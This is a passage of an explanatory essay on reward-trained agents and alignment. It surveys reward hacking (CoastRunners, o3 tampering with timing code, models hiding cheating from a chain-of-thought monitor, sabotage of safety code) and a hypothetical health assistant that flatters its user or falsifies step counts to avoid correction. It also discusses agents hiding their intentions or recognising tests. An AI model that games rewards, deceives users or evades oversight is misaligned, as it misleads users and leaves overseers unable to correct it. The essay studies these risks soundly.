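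A model that only repeated experts' opinions would have rated the 3SUM hypothesis as probably true. These models went beyond the human record in that they established results nobody knew. But the proofs use definitions and techniques that people developed, so a model might reach them by combining ideas from its training data in new ways. The companies have published little that helps show whether it needed RL to do so. They haven't released the training data, the problems used in RL or a comparison with the base models. Yue and colleagues' test could help answer this by giving the base model the same problems many times and using Lean to find any valid proof.

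The best available clue is Pachocki's remark, as summarized by overfeed.news, that groundbreaking mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. Earlier models such as o3 had a great deal of RL but a log-perplexity of 0.90, and produced nothing comparable. This fits the law Shen and colleagues found in chess, that better pretraining makes RL more productive, and Pachocki's view that the models' intelligence comes mainly from prediction. But companies also increased RL over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing how much pretraining and RL each contributed.

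Most of the October problems needed only one prompt, so the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, and its discoveries came from reasoning with what it had already learned. AlphaProof, by contrast, had trained for days on variants of a single olympiad problem. Silver and Sutton expected discovery to require testing ideas against the world. In mathematics, that requirement was easy to meet because a model can check each step as it works.

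## What would a reward-trained agent pursue, and could its reward be corrected in time?

A proof checker rewards almost exactly what a mathematician wants, but most goals have no such check. Someone training a robot to tidy a room might press a reward button each time a piece of rubbish goes into the bin. During training, the reward arrives as the room gets cleaner and an object lands in the bin, so the robot could end up pursuing the reward, the clean room its designer wanted, or objects landing in the bin. If it pursues the reward, it will press the button itself once it can reach it. If it pursues a clean room, it will ignore the button and keep the room clean. If it pursues objects landing in the bin, it may throw away the owner's keys when it runs out of rubbish. All three goals lead to the same behaviour as long as there is rubbish on the floor and the button is out of reach.

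### Does an agent come to seek its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward-trained agent usually won't seek reward itself. He describes reward as something that changes the agent. Suppose a robot is rewarded, by the press of a button, when it drops a can in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising the can and reaching for it. The robot had no thoughts about the button, so training doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it.

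This argument applies to algorithms such as PPO that learn only from actions the agent has tried. If a robot would reach for the button in one attempt out of a billion, there is only about a 1% chance that it does so in ten million attempts, and training can't reinforce the behavior until it happens.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. Turner adds that a capable robot that cares about tidying would avoid the reward button, because it could foresee that pressing the button would make it stop tidying. People who love their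 families avoid heroin for a similar reason.

Turner allows for exceptions. A robot that hits the button by accident early in training may well become hooked on pressing it, so its designers should keep the button out of its reach. He also left open what happens when training starts from a language model, which already has a concept of reward. Training could then reinforce any thoughts the model has about reward. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce it.

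Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), but about a different kind of agent, one that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans to get as much of it as possible. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is true by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

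Suppose the box shows 0.6 and γ is 0.99. The agent can then expect a return of 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60 if it carries on as before. If the camera is what counts, the card raises the return to 100. If the box is what counts, the agent has wasted one step and lost at most 0.6. Let p be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis. The test is worthwhile if

40p > 0.6(1 − p)

which holds whenever p is above about 1.5%. Having found that the card works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing it, and more resources would always make it a little safer. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably come into conflict with people. Their argument assumes, among other things, that such tests are cheap and that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.

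The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Turner's robot has to stumble on the button before training can make it seek the button, whereas an agent that plans can work out what the button would do without touching it. Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan with a world model that also predicts reward, so their agents are closer to the one Cohen and colleagues describe.

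Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning planning agents, takes a position between the two. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) and the discussion below it, he points out that such an agent usually judges a plan with its learned value function before any reward arrives. Past rewards shaped that function, so the agent comes to want whatever in the world tended to come just before reward. A robot might want its reward button pressed, and seize the button, but have no interest in opening the wall to short-circuit the wire behind it.

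Byrnes points out that many people refuse an addictive drug they would find highly rewarding. Some alcoholics in effect edit their own reward function to protect what they value, by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the person, but if an AI agent did the same, its designer would lose the means of correcting it. So Byrnes agrees with Turner that agents need not seek reward as such, but he doesn't find this reassuring.

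### What agents have pursued in games

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

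This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The reward was at fault, because the designers wanted the boat to race but rewarded it for hitting targets. The boat's behaviour doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the score or the targets, since hitting targets always raised the score.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to pursue something that had coincided with the reward during training, as Turner's argument predicts.

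The problem in CoinRun is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. But a designer can remove only the coincidences they think of, and an agent in the real world will meet many others.

### A capped reward that agents could reset

An agent that can always collect more reward has a reason to go to extremes, so some researchers have proposed capping the reward. Appetite works like this, because food stops being rewarding to an animal that is full. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether the cap protects the reward from tampering.

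The main task was a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, the agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew slowly, and the agent's total drive was

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

which is 0.75 at the start. At every step, the agent received the fall in D as an additional reward, or the rise as a penalty. Added up over an episode, these rewards come to the starting drive minus the final one, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from them. Metoyer then gave the agent a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at once earns the whole 0.75. Pressing it again later earns only what the agent has lost in the meantime as its needs grew back.

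The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it. Finishing the task would still have earned them more reward. On every one of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could press the button once or twice, then finish the task and earn at least 1.46, about twice the most it could earn without finishing.

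The failed agents were still choosing among their seven actions almost at random, so they pressed the button about once every seven steps without having become fixated on it. Picking up the key normally gives a reward of about 0.25, but seven steps after a press, at the slower of the two growth rates tested, it gives only about 0.002. The button may therefore have removed most of the reward that would have guided the agents to the key and the door. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one comparison agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with needs and a button. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 had little effect.

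These agents pursued neither the highest reward nor the designer's goal. The study supports Turner's claim that training on a reward need not produce an agent that maximises it. It also weakens the hope that a cap makes tampering harmless. The tasks were tiny and the learning algorithm was standard, so a better one might have found the highest-reward policy, which still uses the button but gets the work done.

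### Reward hacking in language models

Language models now exploit loopholes much as the boat did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its programs. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. One likely reason the rate was higher on the research tasks is that the model had access to information about how METR would score them. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this behaviour, it answered no every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

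Penalising the visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read a model's chain of thought and catch plans to cheat. When they also trained the first model to avoid thoughts that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without mentioning its plans.

Learning to cheat can also make a model misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where they worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented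 most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. Its understanding of the task therefore partly determined what it learned from the reward, whereas a simple game agent has no such understanding.

In nearly all these cases, the models found unintended ways to pass a test and did not pursue the reward signal itself. Metoyer cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on tasks with loopholes later altered their own reward, but in well under 1% of trials. Companies have since become better at closing loopholes. Christiano, who invented RLHF at OpenAI, says in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

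### Correcting a health assistant

Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is meant to let people correct such errors during use. They write that a misaligned reward function "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In their example, the reward of a system told to make paperclips could be changed when people became concerned, before the system had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people revise the goals they set one another when someone games them, and add that neither method guarantees perfect alignment.

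Their health assistant can show when this works. Let H, S and K score the user's resting heart rate, sleep and steps each week, from 0 (bad) to 1 (the user's target). The assistant's reward starts as

r = 0.2H + 0.2S + 0.6K

and at the end of each week the user rates their satisfaction out of 10. A separate network adjusts the three weights to raise that rating. The corrected weights in the table are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

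| Plan | H | S | K | Reward, first weights | Reward, corrected weights | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late in the evening | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 4 |
| Moderate exercise and early nights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Long late walks, plus flattery | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 8 |

At first the assistant recommends long walks late in the evening, and they exhaust the user. The user gives it a rating of 4, and the network shifts enough weight from steps to sleep that early nights become the better plan. A shift of 0.14 would have been enough. Nobody had to know the right weights in advance, and a bad week of sleep did no lasting harm.

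Now suppose the assistant has learned that low ratings lead to new weights, and that a few compliments just before the weekly question raise the rating from 4 to 8. Because the user appears satisfied, the network leaves the weights unchanged. The assistant continues to earn 0.78 a week, instead of the 0.73 it would have earned after a correction. If it judges the early nights by its present weights, they are worth only 0.66. It gains from the flattery either way, and the user's sleep stays at 0.3.

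This kind of flattery is already familiar. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026) reports that Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, calls it "social reward hacking" because a system that aims for users' approval will find flattery the most efficient way to get it. The problem is more direct when the user's feedback is the agent's overall reward, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, because the assistant then gains from a higher rating immediately, without having to consider its future weights.

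The assistant could also falsify a signal. If it could edit the step count, it could inflate the count while the user stayed at home and slept well, giving scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Under the corrected weights that earns 0.75, slightly more than honest exercise, and a well-rested user may not complain for months. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common source of this weakness in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. People value steps as a means to health, but this assistant earns reward for them whether or not they make anyone healthier. A separate reward for honesty, in line with Vamplew and colleagues' case for several objectives, would help only if the assistant couldn't falsify that signal too.

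Correction by feedback works if the user notices the harm, the harm is reversible, and the agent can't easily change what the user reports. A shorter planning horizon also helps. An assistant that optimizes only this week's reward has no reason to flatter the user for a rating that comes later. But Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years, and an assistant can't train someone for a marathon without planning beyond the current week.

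### Byrnes's critique and the replies to it

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from reinforcement, but strongly disagrees that they know how to make it safe. He imagines a reward that combines a hundred measured signals, with user feedback setting the weight on each. He argues that if every weighting leads a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. An agent that maximised heart rate, sleep and steps could threaten to kill its user unless they exercised. One that maximised a Spanish exam score in five years could bribe the examiner or copy itself to earn money for tutors.

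His second argument concerns the usual way of fixing such faults, in which developers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, and change the reward. That works for the CoastRunners boat, but an agent good enough at planning will treat a possible correction as one more obstacle to plan around. It may hide its intentions until correction is no longer possible. The flattering assistant does this on a small scale. Byrnes therefore expects the method to produce better and better products for quite a while and then fail suddenly, so early commercial success would not show that the problem was solved.

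Third, Byrnes thinks today's language models give a misleading impression of how later agents will behave. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people wrote, so it picks up human habits, including kindness. Most people are kind partly because evolution gave them social instincts that make other people's welfare rewarding. An agent trained almost entirely on measured signals would have neither source of kindness. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he adds that designers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language, so they can't simply ask an agent to be decent.

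Byrnes's critique is weaker where it assumes that every possible reward is bad. He says he is guessing at what Silver and Sutton's vague sketch means, and the network that computes their adjustable reward could be a language model that doesn't treat a request for fitness as permission for coercion. Byrnes answers that an agent would still cheat a learned judge, but in different ways. There is some evidence for this, since RLHF already needs a penalty to stop models from exploiting the reward model, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that optimising a learned substitute for the true reward can be dangerous. But an imperfect judge might still rule out the worst plans. How well it did so would depend on whether it improved as fast as the agent, and neither side has shown whether it would.

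A reader who discussed the essay with Byrnes replied that reward hacking also makes an agent less useful, so developers may have to solve it before they can build anything very powerful. The great successes of pure reinforcement learning, such as AlphaZero, came in games where cheating was practically impossible. Outside such games, an agent might learn to write papers that look good but don't work.

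Byrnes thinks developers could work around this problem without solving it. They could reward the agent only after confirming a result, for instance that $1 billion had arrived in a bank account and nobody had found anything wrong. This would work for an agent that can learn from rare rewards, until the agent could take control of the reward. Byrnes concedes that the same method wouldn't produce trustworthy safety research, because people can't reliably tell when such research is right. The reply therefore holds only for faults that customers notice.

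Another possible solution is to start from a language model, since the agent might then keep the values it absorbed from human text. Silver and Sutton's joint paper permits this. But the more an agent learns from rewards, the less it may resemble the original model, and Anthropic's experiment shows that learning to cheat can make a model behave worse in other situations. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because some people are both brilliant and kind, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it, and he has no plan of his own.

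### Distress and physical experiments

Silver and Sutton also suggest that learning from experience might be safer because an agent that keeps learning can notice changes that a fixed system would miss, such as broken hardware or a pandemic. It could also recognise when its behaviour is causing "human concern, dissatisfaction, or distress" and change it.

The first half of this argument is sound, because an agent that can't adapt may do harm through ignorance. But an agent that can recognise distress won't necessarily want to relieve it. Byrnes points out that a hunter can understand what an animal is trying to do without wanting to help it. If the reward penalises signs of distress, the agent may remove the cause, but it may also find it easier to remove the signs, for example by keeping bad news from the user. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't want to claim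 to have the answers, and that making this kind of system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

The other reason is that physical experiments take time, which "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself. The brake could be strong in medicine. If a new drug takes ten years, six of them for trials in patients, an AI that did all the other work a hundred times as fast would still need just over six years.

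It is much weaker in AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI research might speed itself up enough to produce such a system. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion of this kind will lead to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both estimates are high enough that it would be risky to rely on experiments being slow.

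Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks, because agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. Such autonomy would make the flattering assistant harder to catch, and so would reasoning that people can't interpret.

### Sutton and Silver on control

Sutton doubts that people should try to control AI's goals in the long run. He told Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and then reach superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He agreed that the outcome could be good or bad and that people should try to make it good. But he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since people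 want different futures.

Patel suggested giving AI the kind of values parents try to give their children, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, then accepted general principles as a reasonable aim. He added a principle of his own, that any change should be voluntary.

In a lecture in Singapore, Sutton said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He fears that central authorities would abuse such power and stifle cooperation. He would rather change the world AI systems operate in, instead of the systems themselves, so that cooperating is the natural thing for them to do.

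Good institutions do make people behave better, and Sutton's worry about concentrated power is reasonable. But an agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so has no reason to continue when the benefit ends. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have gained from trade with the people living there but often gained more by killing or enslaving them. He also accuses Sutton of treating a permanent world dictatorship as the only alternative to building superintelligence as fast as possible, which leaves out building it with goals that include human welfare. Sutton denies wanting human extinction, and Byrnes doesn't think he wants it.

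Silver puts more emphasis on safety. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he says that training agents in simulations will help because Ineffable Intelligence can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. Simulation solves part of the problem of correcting a reward in time, since operators can stop it, change the reward and start again without anyone getting hurt.

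Watching an agent has the same limit here as in CoinRun, where the agent seemed to be pursuing the coin until someone moved it. Ineffable's researchers would have to create situations in which kindness no longer brings reward, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise these as tests. Training in simulation also removes much of the natural brake that Silver and Sutton described, because a simulated year can pass in minutes.

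Ravi Mhatre, whose firm has invested in Ineffable, told WIRED that Silver's approach may produce better-aligned AI because it learns less from human behaviour. Byrnes, by contrast, believes human text is the main reason today's models are kind. Mhatre has a point, because human text also contains plenty of deceit and cruelty for a model to learn. But leaving the text out removes the good examples too, and Silver has not said publicly what reward would replace them.
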